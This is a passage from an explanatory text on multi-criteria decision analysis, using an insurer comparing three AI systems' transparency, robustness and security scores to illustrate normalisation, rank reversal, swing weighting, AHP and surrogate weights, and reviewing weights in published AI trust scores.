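The sum allows compensation, so strength on one quality can make up for weakness on another. A's 80 for transparency makes up for its 60 for security, point for point. The analysts have therefore treated one more item on the disclosure checklist as making up for one more successful attack in every hundred, probably without noticing. Equal weights are a judgement, like any other weights. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, describes computer simulations in which weights based on a simple ranking of the criteria identified the best option more often than equal weights did. Equal weights keep the arithmetic here easy to follow, and setting better ones is a separate problem.

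Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Decision Models*, attach four conditions to a weighted sum of raw scores:

- The scores are real quantities and not just codes for an order.
- Equal steps on a scale have equal worth, wherever on the scale they occur.
- The weights are rates of exchange between the units of the scales.
- The qualities don't interact in the decision-maker's preferences.

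The insurer's transparency column already strains the first condition, because its checklist items differ in importance. Value functions help with the second.

### Value functions

The simplest value function is a straight line. The British government's 2009 manual *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a project that creates regional jobs. If the likely range is 200 to 1,000 jobs, 200 jobs score 0, 600 score 50 and 1,000 score 100. For office space the manual uses a curve, because people value extra room much less once they have about 250 square metres.

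Transparency may follow a similar curve, because a supplier may disclose its training data and known failures first and its organisation chart last. For security, the curve may bend the other way. Suppose the insurer expects each attacker to make ten independent attempts and only cares whether any of them succeeds. The value of resisting a share r of attacks is then r¹⁰, the chance of resisting all ten.

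| System | Share of attacks resisted | Chance of surviving ten attempts | Composite with straight lines | Composite with the security curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.700 | 0.502 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.107 | 0.717 | 0.486 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.667 | 0.550 |

C moves from last place to first, although the weights and the test results are the same. Both the ten independent attempts and the straight line are assumptions. The straight line implies that going from 60 to 75 is worth as much as going from 80 to 95.

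Analysts can draw such a curve by asking the board which security score is halfway in worth between 0 and 100, then repeating the question for the ranges below and above that score until they have enough points. On the ten-attempt curve, the first answer would be about 93.

Some economists distrust these questions because people's actual choices don't reveal how much bigger one improvement is than another. Smith and Dyer quote Mark Machina, who wrote in 1981 that he would respond to such a question by "asking what it meant". Analysts can avoid the objection by asking only about choices. Bouyssou and colleagues imagine such an interview with Thierry, a Belgian student choosing a used sports car in 1993. Thierry says he would be equally happy with a car that costs €16,500 and covers a kilometre from a standing start in 29.5 seconds, and one that costs €17,500 and takes 29.2. The analyst then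 asks what time would justify paying another €1,000, starting from 29.2 seconds and repeating the question from each answer. Thierry answers 28.9, 28.7, 28.5, 28.3 and 28.1. He would pay the same for each step, so each is worth the same to him, but the steps shrink from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds. His value function therefore gets steeper as cars get faster.

These questions are hard to answer, and a different starting point can produce a different curve. The insurer would probably do better to estimate a few rough midpoints and check whether the top-ranked system changes when the curve does.

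Abbas (2010) notes in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* that a value function is enough to rank options when each one leads to a single known outcome. The insurer's scores are estimates, so a cautious board might need a utility function, which also reflects its attitude to risk.

### Normalisation and rank reversal

All three of the insurer's columns happen to run from 0 to 100. If one of them were a response time in seconds, the analysts would first have to put the columns on a common scale, which is what normalisation does. A popular method is min-max normalisation, which sets the worst option on each quality to 0 and the best to 1:

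normalised score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

For B's security, this gives (80 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 0.57. With equal weights, the composite scores become 0.66 for B, 0.44 for C and 0.33 for A. B still ranks first, but A and C have changed places.

A fourth supplier now offers system D, which scores 20 for transparency, 20 for robustness and 0 for security. D is worse than the other three systems on everything, so nobody would buy it.

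| System | Average of raw percentages | Min-max without D | Min-max with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| B | 71.7 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| C | 66.7 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| D | 13.3 | | 0.00 |

A now wins. This is a rank reversal: the order of A and B has changed only because a third system joined the table.

Dividing by the range causes this. Without D, the robustness scores span 15 points, from 70 to 85, and the transparency scores span 50. One point of robustness therefore adds 1/15 to the normalised score and one point of transparency adds 1/50, so a point of robustness counts more than three times as much, although the weights are equal. Adding D widens the robustness range to 65 points and the transparency range to 60, so a point of robustness then counts slightly less than a point of transparency.

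B beats A by 15 points on robustness and 20 on security. Before D was added, these leads were worth 1.00 and 0.57 normalised points, together far more than A's lead of 0.60 on transparency. With D included, they are worth 0.23 and 0.21, while A's transparency lead is still worth 0.50.

Another common method divides each score by the highest in its column. It gives B 0.822, A 0.818 and C 0.752, and D doesn't affect these results because it doesn't have the highest score in any column. But the ranking can still depend on which options are in the table. When Bouyssou and colleagues used this method on Thierry's 14 cars, a Nissan ranked just ahead of a Peugeot. When they kept only the four cars on his shortlist and used the same weights, the Peugeot ranked ahead of the Nissan.

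The insurer can prevent rank reversal by fixing both ends of each scale before looking at the offers. If it fixes them at 0 and 100, it gets the raw averages in the table, and D scores 13.3 without changing the other scores. *Multi-criteria analysis* calls this global scaling when the ends are the worst and best levels likely to occur in decisions of the same general type. Local scaling uses the worst and best of the current options, as min-max does.

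The manual also states that the choice between global and local scaling should make no difference to the ranking, which seems to contradict the example. This is true if the analysts adjust the weights whenever the scales change. To cancel D's effect, they would have to replace the equal weights with about 0.145 for transparency, 0.525 for robustness and 0.329 for security, which restores the order B, C, A. But people who think of weights as the importance of each quality won't do this, because a bad offer doesn't make robustness more important. Fixing the ends of the scales is safer because the weights then don't need adjusting.

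They do not determine where the ends should be. Suppose the insurer decides that 50 is the lowest acceptable security score and sets that to 0, while the other scales still run from 0 to 100. Each security point then counts twice as much, and C ties with B at 0.65. As Bouyssou and colleagues point out, the imprecision now lies in the choice of the worst acceptable level. This is still an improvement, because the insurer can debate the level in advance and its answer won't change when another supplier is added.

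### Preferential independence

The most demanding condition is that the qualities be mutually preferentially independent. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) developed the theory behind this condition in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. A group of qualities is preferentially independent of the others if people's preferences among systems that differ only on that group do not depend on the levels of the other qualities. For example, the trade-off between transparency and robustness must not depend on the level of security. If this is true of every group, the qualities are mutually preferentially independent. Smith and Dyer state that, with three or more qualities, an additive value function exists if and only if the qualities meet this condition.

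A weighted sum is valid only if the insurer's trade-off between transparency and robustness does not depend on the security score. For example, an insurer might compare two offers that both score 95 for security. Offer X scores 50 for transparency and 75 for robustness, and offer Y scores 30 and 85. The insurer prefers X because it would give up 10 points of robustness for 20 points of transparency. If both security scores were 60 instead, the security term would still be the same for X and Y, so the additive model would still rank X higher. If the insurer then prefers Y, no weights or value functions can reproduce its preferences.

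A sensible insurer could switch in this way. Suppose X's supplier discloses, among other things, how the system recognises suspicious letters. If the system resists 95 attacks in 100, this information may help attackers very little. If it resists only 60, attackers could use the information to choose which of its many gaps to try, and the insurer may prefer the less transparent system that copes better with damaged letters.

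Before abandoning the weighted sum, the insurer should find out whether transparency and security are linked in fact or only in its preferences. Bouyssou and colleagues stress that qualities can be strongly correlated and still be preferentially independent. If the security testers had the supplier's documents, the score of 60 already reflects any help the documents gave them. More disclosure would then lower the security score, and the insurer would have no reason to mark down transparency as well. If the testers didn't have the documents, the security score is too high for a supplier that publishes a lot, and the insurer is using its preferences to correct a faulty test. It would do better to repeat the test with the documents.

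Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*, gives similar general advice, which is to diagnose why preferences on one objective depend on another, then divide the attributes into parts or replace them with others that depend on each other less. The insurer could split transparency into the explanations given to customers and the technical details that attackers could use. Explanations to customers may be welcome at any level of security, and the supplier could show the technical details to auditors in confidence.

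*Multi-criteria analysis* suggests testing whether people can score the options on one criterion without knowing their scores on any other. It gives the example of a trifle, which can fail the test because a person's enjoyment may depend on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, not on the sum of their amounts. If the test fails, analysts can merge the two criteria or reject every option below a minimum level. An insurer that required a security score of at least 80 would never have to compare X and Y at 60, but it would also have to reject A, so it needs to be sure that 80 is the right minimum.

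The manual's question is stricter than preferential independence. It comes closer to what Smith and Dyer call difference independence, which requires the size of an improvement on one quality, and not just the order of the options, to be unaffected by the others. Analysts need this condition if they want to ask for midpoints one quality at a time. Smith and Dyer show what happens without it, using a person who values a life as

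health quality × √(years) × a function of yearly spending

This person's preferences satisfy preferential independence. Asked for the midpoint between a health quality of 0.2 and 1, the person would naturally say 0.6. But an additive model ranks lives correctly only if it uses the logarithm of health quality, which puts the midpoint at about 0.45. An analyst who accepts 0.6, and does the same for years and spending, gets a sum that can rank lives in the wrong order. Even specialists can make this mistake. Smith and Dyer found published applications that justified the additive model by preferential independence alone.

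### What can replace the sum

When the size of an improvement depends on the other qualities but the order of the options does not, analysts can use a multiplicative form. The simplest version multiplies the values, which for the insurer gives 0.340 for B (0.50 × 0.85 × 0.80), 0.336 for A and 0.214 for C. Ten more points of transparency would add 0.071 to C's score but only 0.042 to A's, because C's security and robustness have a larger product. An insurer that values transparency more in a secure system might find this reasonable.

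However, the product can't reproduce the switch between X and Y. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the product orders options as an additive model would and must rank X above Y at every level of security.

The Choquet integral is more flexible, because it gives weights to groups of qualities as well as to single ones. A group's weight can be larger or smaller than the sum of its members' weights. Suppose the insurer gives robustness and security a weight of 0.5 each on their own, but only 0.8 as a pair, and the three qualities together always have a weight of 1. For X with a security score of 95, the calculation goes up from the lowest value:

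1. All three qualities reach 0.50, which contributes 0.50 × 1 = 0.50.
2. Robustness and security both go on to 0.75, which contributes 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.
3. Security alone goes on to 0.95, which contributes 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10.

X scores 0.80, and Y scores 0.79 by the same steps. With a security score of 60, X scores 0.655 and Y scores 0.665, so the order switches as the insurer wanted.

The Choquet integral's flexibility requires the insurer to answer extra questions, because each group of qualities needs a weight, as does each single quality. Three qualities need six weights, and ten need 1,022. The calculation also compares values across qualities, so 0.6 for security must mean as much satisfaction as 0.6 for transparency. Neither the product nor the Choquet integral can lower a system's score when one of its values rises, so if more disclosure really does make a system worse, the insurer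 has to redefine transparency.

### Double counting

Double counting happens when the same benefit enters the sum through more than one column and so gets more weight than intended. Suppose the insurer's analysts add a column called "resilience", and the suppliers fill it with their security results. With equal weights on the four columns, A scores 67.5, while B and C both score 73.75. C moves from last place to a tie for first because security now has half of the total weight. The new column doubles the influence of each security point, as the insurer did earlier by moving the bottom of the security scale to 50.

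Double counting in practice is less obvious than entering the same column twice. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, appraisals of transport schemes sometimes list both the number of accidents avoided and the money saved by avoiding them. Both figures can help explain a scheme, but only one should go into the total.

Two criteria can be correlated without measuring the same thing. The manual describes a drug company that scores new compounds on commercial value and on unmet medical need, which are correlated because drugs for widespread and serious diseases tend to sell well. To test whether one criterion is redundant, the manual suggests imagining two compounds with the same expected profit that differ only in how much medical need they meet. If the company prefers the one that meets more, it values medical need for its own sake and should keep the criterion.

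The insurer can apply this test to "resilience" by imagining two systems with the same transparency, robustness and security scores but different resilience scores, and asking whether it would pay more for the one with the higher score. If nobody on the board can say what benefit the extra points would bring, the insurer should drop the column. The answer depends on what the insurer values, so another buyer with the same table could reasonably keep it.

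### The Confiance.ai method

Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI for industry, tried to turn this theory into an engineering procedure. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-step method, mainly for safety-critical systems such as those in aircraft, vehicles and hospitals.

Engineers first arrange the qualities in a tree, with the overall evaluation at the root and measurable attributes at the leaves. The first draft has four branches: technology (including robustness and security), interaction, ethics, and outside bodies such as auditors and certifiers. Explainability could belong under either ethics or interaction, and the researchers admit their choice was arbitrary. Putting it in only one place keeps it from being counted twice, but a tree doesn't show when two attributes with different names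 depend on the same test.

Next, the engineers choose a metric or another evaluation method for each leaf. They then convert every result to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the property is completely absent and 1 means the system fully satisfies the criterion. The ends of this scale do not depend on the systems under comparison, so adding a system like D couldn't change the order of A and B. The ends are easier to define for some qualities than for others. Full security could mean resisting every attack in a specified test, but it is hard to say what full robustness would be when the standard definition covers "any circumstances".

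For the value functions, Mattioli and colleagues recommend MACBETH, in which people compare options in pairs and describe each difference in attractiveness in words, from "very weak" to "extreme". The insurer might call the step from 30 to 50 on the transparency checklist strong and the step from 50 to 80 weak. Software then looks for numbers that fit all the answers and, if none exist, helps people revise their answers. This is easier than naming midpoints, but people must still judge how strong their preferences are, so MACBETH needs difference independence too.

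In the last step, engineers combine the values. Mattioli and colleagues see the weighted sum's assumption that criteria are independent as a major limitation, because criteria often interact, and they propose the Choquet integral instead. The tree makes the integral more practical, since each branch combines only a few values at a time, and four branches at the top need 14 group weights. But building value functions one quality at a time means assuming that the size of an improvement doesn't depend on the other qualities. The researchers don't explain how to reconcile this with the interactions the integral is meant to handle, and in 2023 they described the aggregation step as work in progress. Their examples cover individual metrics, such as those for classification, so they don't show whether the overall score would be any good.

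The programme later tried another way to combine the values in *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), which kept the same overall method and applied it to robustness, uncertainty and monitoring in machine learning. In tropical algebra, taking the maximum or minimum replaces addition, and ordinary addition replaces multiplication. A weighted sum in this arithmetic adds a weight to each value and keeps only the largest or smallest result, so a single quality can decide the whole score.

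## What a weight means and how weights are elicited

The insurer has to choose weights whichever rule it uses to combine its columns. Its analysts have mostly used equal weights so far. Suppose the board tells them that security matters twice as much as transparency. The analysts can't follow this instruction until they know which ranges of scores the board has in mind.

A weight in a weighted sum is an exchange rate between two scales. The board's sentence is consistent with three different rates, depending on how the scales are set. If they run from the worst offer to the best, security covers 35 points and transparency 50, so giving security twice the weight of transparency makes one security point worth 2.9 transparency points. On scales from 0 to 100, it is worth 2. If the analysts set the scales while the useless system D is still in the table, it is worth 1.3.

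Changing the unit has the same effect as changing the range. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that if Thierry's acceleration times were measured in minutes instead of seconds, their weight would have to be 60 times as large to express the same preferences.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting asks people how much they value specific improvements, instead of how important each criterion is in general. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a guide for civil servants, explains why using the example of buying a family car. Most buyers would call safety very important, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety can't help them choose and should get a low weight.

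The insurer's board imagines a system with the worst score in each column: 30 for transparency, 70 for robustness and 60 for security. It then decides which score it would most like to raise to the best on offer. It chooses security and gives that swing 100 points. The board judges the transparency swing to be worth 60 points and the robustness swing 40. Dividing each swing's points by the total of 200 gives the weights.

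| Quality | Swing | Points | Weight | Points per unit | Weight on 0 to 100 scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 60 to 95 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 / 35 = 2.86 | 0.42 |
| Transparency | 30 to 80 | 60 | 0.30 | 60 / 50 = 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Robustness | 70 to 85 | 40 | 0.20 | 40 / 15 = 2.67 | 0.40 |

The last column expresses the same preferences on full scales. To get it, the analysts divide the points given to each swing by the swing's range, then divide the results by their total. The weight of robustness doubles, from 0.20 to 0.40. Its swing covered only 15 points on the scale, so each of those points was worth a lot.

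Both sets of weights give the same ranking. B scores 0.61, C 0.57 and A 0.30 on the short scales, and 76.6, 75.5 and 67.5 on the full ones. A reader who saw only the last column might conclude, contrary to the board's answers, that the insurer cares almost as much about robustness as about security.

The method assumes that the additive model holds, and this calculation also assumes that value rises linearly along each scale. The method relies on people being able to judge that one improvement is worth 60% of another, and the result can be sensitive to that number. If the board had given transparency 40 points instead of 60, C would have beaten B by 0.630 to 0.629.

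Cost has no weight here. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* also leaves cost out of the weighting and has analysts consider it when they review the results.

### Whether people take the ranges into account

If A's supplier withdraws, the remaining security scores run from 80 to 95, the transparency scores from 30 to 50 and the robustness scores from 75 to 85. These swings are shorter than before, so their points should shrink in proportion, to 43 for security, 24 for transparency and 27 for robustness. B then still leads C by 0.54 to 0.46. If the board keeps its old weights on the new scales, B and C tie at 0.50.

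Psychologists have tested whether people make this adjustment by changing the ranges and asking for weights again. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that people adjusted less than the theory requires. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects results from this and similar studies. Some of them report an index that is 0 when people don't adjust their weights and 1 when they adjust them fully. The index averaged 0.34 in that study and in a later one.

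The wording of the question makes a large difference to the weights. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods in two experiments. People who rated importance directly ignored the ranges, while those who answered swing or trade-off questions took them into account, but not enough. Monat gives the index for these experiments as 0.12 for importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. However, trade-off questions also gave the most important quality more weight than the other two methods did, so they may introduce their own bias.

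People who ignore the ranges aren't necessarily careless. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had college students weight the attributes of apartments and of sites for a natural gas plant. They concluded that people already have plausible ranges in mind and won't change their weights because of a fairly arbitrary change in the options. A board member who hears that A has withdrawn may still be thinking of all the systems on the market. The weights may then be right for that wider range, and the mistake is to multiply them by scores on the narrower range.

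Monat therefore recommends ordinary importance weights and fixed scales whose ends come from the buyer's experience or aspirations. In his example, a buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and compares cars at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Min-max normalisation stretches the $200 difference over the whole scale, so the cheapest car beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0, although the latter is better on fuel economy, performance and style.

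Fixed scales do prevent this, although choosing their ends is still a judgement. Monat also suspects that swing weights on a fixed scale correct for the range twice. That seems wrong, because a board that judged the swings from 0 to 100 directly, and consistently with its earlier answers, would arrive at 0.42, 0.18 and 0.40. Judging those swings is hard in practice, because few board members can picture a system that resists no attacks at all.

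### Trade-offs and the best-worst method

In the trade-off procedure, people name a level that makes two options equally attractive. The analysts describe a system with the best transparency score, 80, and the worst robustness and security scores, 70 and 60. They then ask how high security would have to be in a system with transparency of 30 and robustness of 70 for the board to like it just as much. If the board agrees with its swing weights, it should answer 81, because those weights value the transparency swing at 60% of the security swing, or 21 of its 35 points. The same question for robustness should produce 74.

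People who answer such questions tend to start from the worst level, here 60, and stop too soon. Psychologists call this anchoring. If the board also stopped at 74 for transparency, the weights would be 0.56 for security and 0.22 for each of the others, and C would rank first.

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, tested the effect on 336 people choosing an imaginary flat by rent, distance to work and distance to the shops. In one version, participants adjusted the level of their most important attribute. In the second, they adjusted the other attributes to match an improvement in the least important one.

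| Average weight | Adjusting the most important attribute | Matching the least important attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Middle attribute | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Least important attribute | 0.14 | 0.12 |

These differences are modest on average, but in the most extreme case the middle weight differed by 0.66 between the two versions.

Methods that start from a fixed score have a similar problem. In SMART, people give the least important attribute a low score, such as 10, and rate the others relative to it. Swing weighting starts from the most important attribute. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) compared the two methods with students choosing a means of transport and found that the degree of anchoring differed between them.

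The best-worst method is meant to cancel the bias by asking for comparisons in both directions. People name the most and least important criteria, then compare the most important with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important. Software computes the weights that best fit both sets of answers. Ten criteria require 17 comparisons, while comparing every pair would require 45. The original version asks how much more important one criterion is than another without stating the ranges of the criteria. *Best-worst tradeoff method* (Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei, 2022) uses trade-off questions instead.

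In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, this combined method gave the top two attributes average weights of 0.58 and 0.30, between the results of the one-sided versions. They see this as evidence that it reduces anchoring. This is weaker evidence than it looks because a compromise between two sets of answers will usually fall between them, and nobody knows the participants' true weights. Still, if the two directions disagree badly, the analyst learns that the answers are unreliable, which a one-sided method would not reveal.

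### Pairwise comparison and the analytic hierarchy process

Thomas Saaty introduced the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in the 1970s, and researchers have also applied it to AI systems. People compare the criteria two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. Software turns their words into numbers: 1 for equal, 3 for moderate, 5 for strong, 7 for very strong and 9 for extreme. For example, the board might consider security moderately more important than transparency, transparency moderately more important than robustness, and security strongly more important than robustness.

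| | Security | Transparency | Robustness | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.64 |
| Transparency | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Robustness | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

Saaty took the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector. With three criteria, this gives the same weights as taking the geometric mean of each row and dividing each mean by the sum of the means.

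The answers are not quite consistent. If security is 3 times as important as transparency, and transparency 3 times as important as robustness, security should be 9 times as important as robustness, but the board said 5. The consistency ratio measures the size of such discrepancies:

consistency ratio = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / RI

Here n is the number of criteria, and λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which equals n when the answers are perfectly consistent. RI is the average value of the numerator for matrices filled in at random. For the board, λ is 3.039 and RI is 0.58, so the ratio is 0.03. AHP users usually accept a ratio below 0.10.

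A good consistency ratio shows only that the answers agree with one another. None of the board's answers mentioned a range, so nobody knows what improvement in security they refer to. Converting words to numbers also exaggerates differences. The board's swing points made security 1.7 times as valuable as transparency, which a member might well describe as moderately more important, but AHP converts "moderately" to 3. With these weights, C beats B by 0.67 to 0.57. Bouyssou and colleagues found that doubling the comparison numbers for Thierry's cars, apart from the 1s, raised the weight of cost from 0.35 to 0.49. Bana e Costa and Vansnick criticise the eigenvector method because it can give the smaller ratio to the preference that people judged stronger.

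The best-known objection concerns the next step, in which AHP combines the weights with the options' scores. The original form of AHP turns the scores on each criterion into shares that add up to 1. Belton and Gear showed in 1983 that adding a copy of the preferred option could then change the winner. Adding a copy also changes the winner in the insurer's example, with weights of 0.50 for security, 0.30 for transparency and 0.20 for robustness, if the analysts use the percentages as ratio scores.

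| System | Three offers | With a copy of A added |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.339 | 0.248 |
| B | 0.338 | 0.255 |
| C | 0.324 | 0.249 |

A falls from first place to last because another supplier has offered the same product. The copy raises the transparency total by half, from 160 to 240, but the security total by only a quarter, from 235 to 295. Each transparency point therefore loses more of its value than each security point, which hurts A because its score depends on transparency.

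Saaty and his supporters replied that such reversals can be legitimate. When people judge options relative to one another, a new option can change the value of the old ones, as a collector may value a print less after learning that there are others. *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) accepts that ranks can change under relative measurement, and points to AHP's "ideal mode" as a way to preserve them. This mode divides each score by the best one in its column, which puts B first with or without the copy. Saaty's *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes* states that the ranks of independent options must stay the same unless a new option brings in new criteria and changes people's judgements.

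By that standard, the insurer's reversal is an error, because a copy of A gives the board no new information about how well any system reads letters. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) attributes such errors to a missing link between the normalisation and the weights. The same missing link can reverse ranks when analysts remove a criterion that doesn't distinguish between the options. The insurer's analysts could restore the link by increasing each weight in proportion to the growth of its column total. The weights would then be 0.34 for transparency, 0.19 for robustness and 0.47 for security, and A would lead again.

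### Rankings and equal weights

People often find it easier to put criteria in order than to give them numbers. Surrogate weights are weights that a formula derives from such an order. The insurer's order is security, transparency, robustness, and Danielson describes three classic formulas for n criteria:

- Rank sum gives the criteria n, n − 1 and so on down to 1, then divides by the total. The insurer gets 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.
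- Rank reciprocal uses 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, again divided by the total. The insurer gets 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.
- Rank-order centroid averages all the sets of weights that fit the order. The criterion in position i gets (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n) / n, which gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

B wins with rank sum, and C wins with the other two. An order doesn't show how large the gaps between the weights are, so each formula has to assume something about them. The centroid assumes that every set of weights that fits the order is equally likely.

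The centroid did better than the other two formulas in simulations by Barron and Barrett in 1996, and newer formulas did better in later simulations. These studies generate "true" weights at random and count how often a formula picks the same option as those weights, so the results depend on how the researchers generate them. Simos's method collects a little more information by having people sort cards with the names of the criteria and insert blank cards where they see larger gaps, but the analyst must still supply one number that the cards don't provide. With any formula, people should rank the swings rather than importance in general, because otherwise the weights won't reflect the ranges.

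Equal weights can be set without asking anyone any questions. Their best-known defence is Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which argued that even equally weighted sums often predict outcomes better than experts' intuition. 1000minds' *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA/MCDM)* similarly reports that simple linear models have outperformed intuitive judgement in many studies, though the company sells software for building such models.

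This evidence comes mainly from prediction, where researchers can later check who was right. The insurer's weights express its preferences, so no later event will show whether 0.30 was the right weight for transparency. Equal weights also work best when the criteria tend to rise and fall together, because most sets of weights then rank the systems similarly. The insurer's transparency and security scores move in opposite directions, so its ranking depends heavily on the weights it chooses.

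### Weights from data and from surveys

Some methods calculate weights from the table of scores without asking anyone. Entropy weighting gives a column more weight the more unevenly its total is spread across the options. The insurer's transparency scores are the most uneven and its robustness scores are almost even, so transparency gets 0.79, security 0.18 and robustness 0.03, and A wins easily. CRITIC is similar but also accounts for correlations between columns. Danielson considers such methods valuable complements when analysts have no information about preferences.

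Weights calculated from how much the suppliers' results vary don't measure what matters to the buyer. The suppliers' disclosures vary a lot, but that doesn't mean the insurer cares a lot about disclosure. The weights also depend on how the analysts record the results. If they count successful attacks (40, 20 and 5) instead of attacks resisted, the weight of security rises from 0.18 to 0.75.

The table applies the different weights to the min-max scores of the three original offers.

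| Method | Transparency | Robustness | Security | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| AHP comparisons | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Rank sum | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
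| Entropy | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

Analysts can also infer weights from people's overall choices. Thierry ranked five cars he knew, and a program called Prefcalc searched for value functions and weights that would reproduce his ranking. It gave cost a weight of 0.43 and acceleration 0.23, and he agreed with much of the result but not with its treatment of braking. The method assumes that the additive model is right, and many different weights can fit a short ranking. For example, if the insurer ranked its offers B, C, A, the swing, rank-sum and equal weights would all fit.

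Stated-preference surveys extend this idea to many people. Respondents see pairs of imaginary systems, such as one that is more transparent and one that resists more attacks, and say which they prefer. A statistical model then estimates the weights that best explain their choices. 1000minds describes software that can survey thousands of people, including the general population. Because the questions state actual levels, the weights already reflect the ranges being compared. But respondents choose between products they will never use, and many may not know what resisting 95 attacks in 100 would mean for them. If half of them care mostly about transparency and half about security, the average weights can also fail to describe anyone.

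### Whose weights should count

The board may disagree with the people who will work with the system. Suppose three of the insurer's departments answer the swing questions separately.

| Department | Security points | Transparency points | Robustness points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT security | 100 | 20 | 30 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Legal | 50 | 100 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
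| Claims | 50 | 30 | 100 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Average | | | | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Each department has a different favourite, and B has the best average. Averaging gives every department a say and tends to favour an option that most of them find acceptable, as B is second choice for both IT security and legal. B would still have the best average if any one department were left out, so the insurer could choose it without settling the argument about weights.

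The average assumes, however, that a score of 0.5 means as much to one department as to another. Because each department's weights add up to 1, every department has the same influence, even if the legal department has far more at stake. A department can also shift the result by exaggerating, giving its favourite quality 100 points and the others none.

If the analysts report the rows separately, the board can see who would lose if it chose B. This suits a published comparison, whose readers have different needs and can use the row closest to their own. But the insurer has to buy one system, so separate rows only postpone its decision, and a manager who already prefers C can point to the row that favors C.

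Negotiation can change the weights. The UK government guide recommends a workshop in which a trained facilitator seeks agreement on the scores and weights, records any remaining differences, and later tests whether those differences affect the ranking. The departments may find that they disagree about facts that someone can check. For example, the lawyers may have given transparency 100 points because they believe a court would ask for the documents on the checklist. However, the final weights may reflect the participants' seniority or stamina more than their arguments.

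Nobody at such a workshop represents the claimants, who would suffer if an attacker stole their medical records or the system misfiled their letters. A survey could add a row for them, but the insurer would still have to decide how much that row should count relative to the other three.

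## The weights used in published AI trust scores

A buyer who doesn't want to run workshops can use a published trust score. Its weights are already set, so the buyer relies on the judgement of whoever chose them.

### Who sets the weights

Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren (2025), in *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, asked seven experts in computer science and statistics to compare five criteria: fairness, robustness, integrity (protection against tampering), explainability and safety. They used a fuzzy version of AHP, which lets people answer with a range when they hesitate, such as "at least medium importance". Averaging the experts' comparisons of fairness with the other criteria gave a range of 2.89 to 4.71 on a scale from 0 to 6, almost a third of the scale. The researchers then converted the midpoint of each criterion's range into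 a weight, so the final weights don't show the experts' hesitation. Fairness got the highest weight and explainability the lowest.

*Evaluation of trustworthy artificial intelligent healthcare applications using multi-criteria decision-making approach* (Alsalem, Alamoodi and colleagues, 2024) used only three experts, who each rated the importance of seven attributes from 1 to 5.

| Attribute | Ratings | Weight |
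|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 5, 4, 4 | 0.174 |
| Privacy and data governance | 4, 5, 4 | 0.169 |
| Accountability | 3, 4, 5 | 0.155 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 3, 5, 4 | 0.152 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 4, 4, 3 | 0.137 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2, 3, 3 | 0.107 |
| Human agency and oversight | 2, 3, 2 | 0.106 |

Transparency and privacy received the same three ratings in a different order. Transparency probably came first because the method divides each rating by the total that expert gave. The first expert gave fewer points in total than the second, so a 5 from the first counted for more. A fourth expert could easily have reversed the ranking. The experts also rated how important each attribute is in general, so the weights probably don't reflect how much the applications differed on each one.

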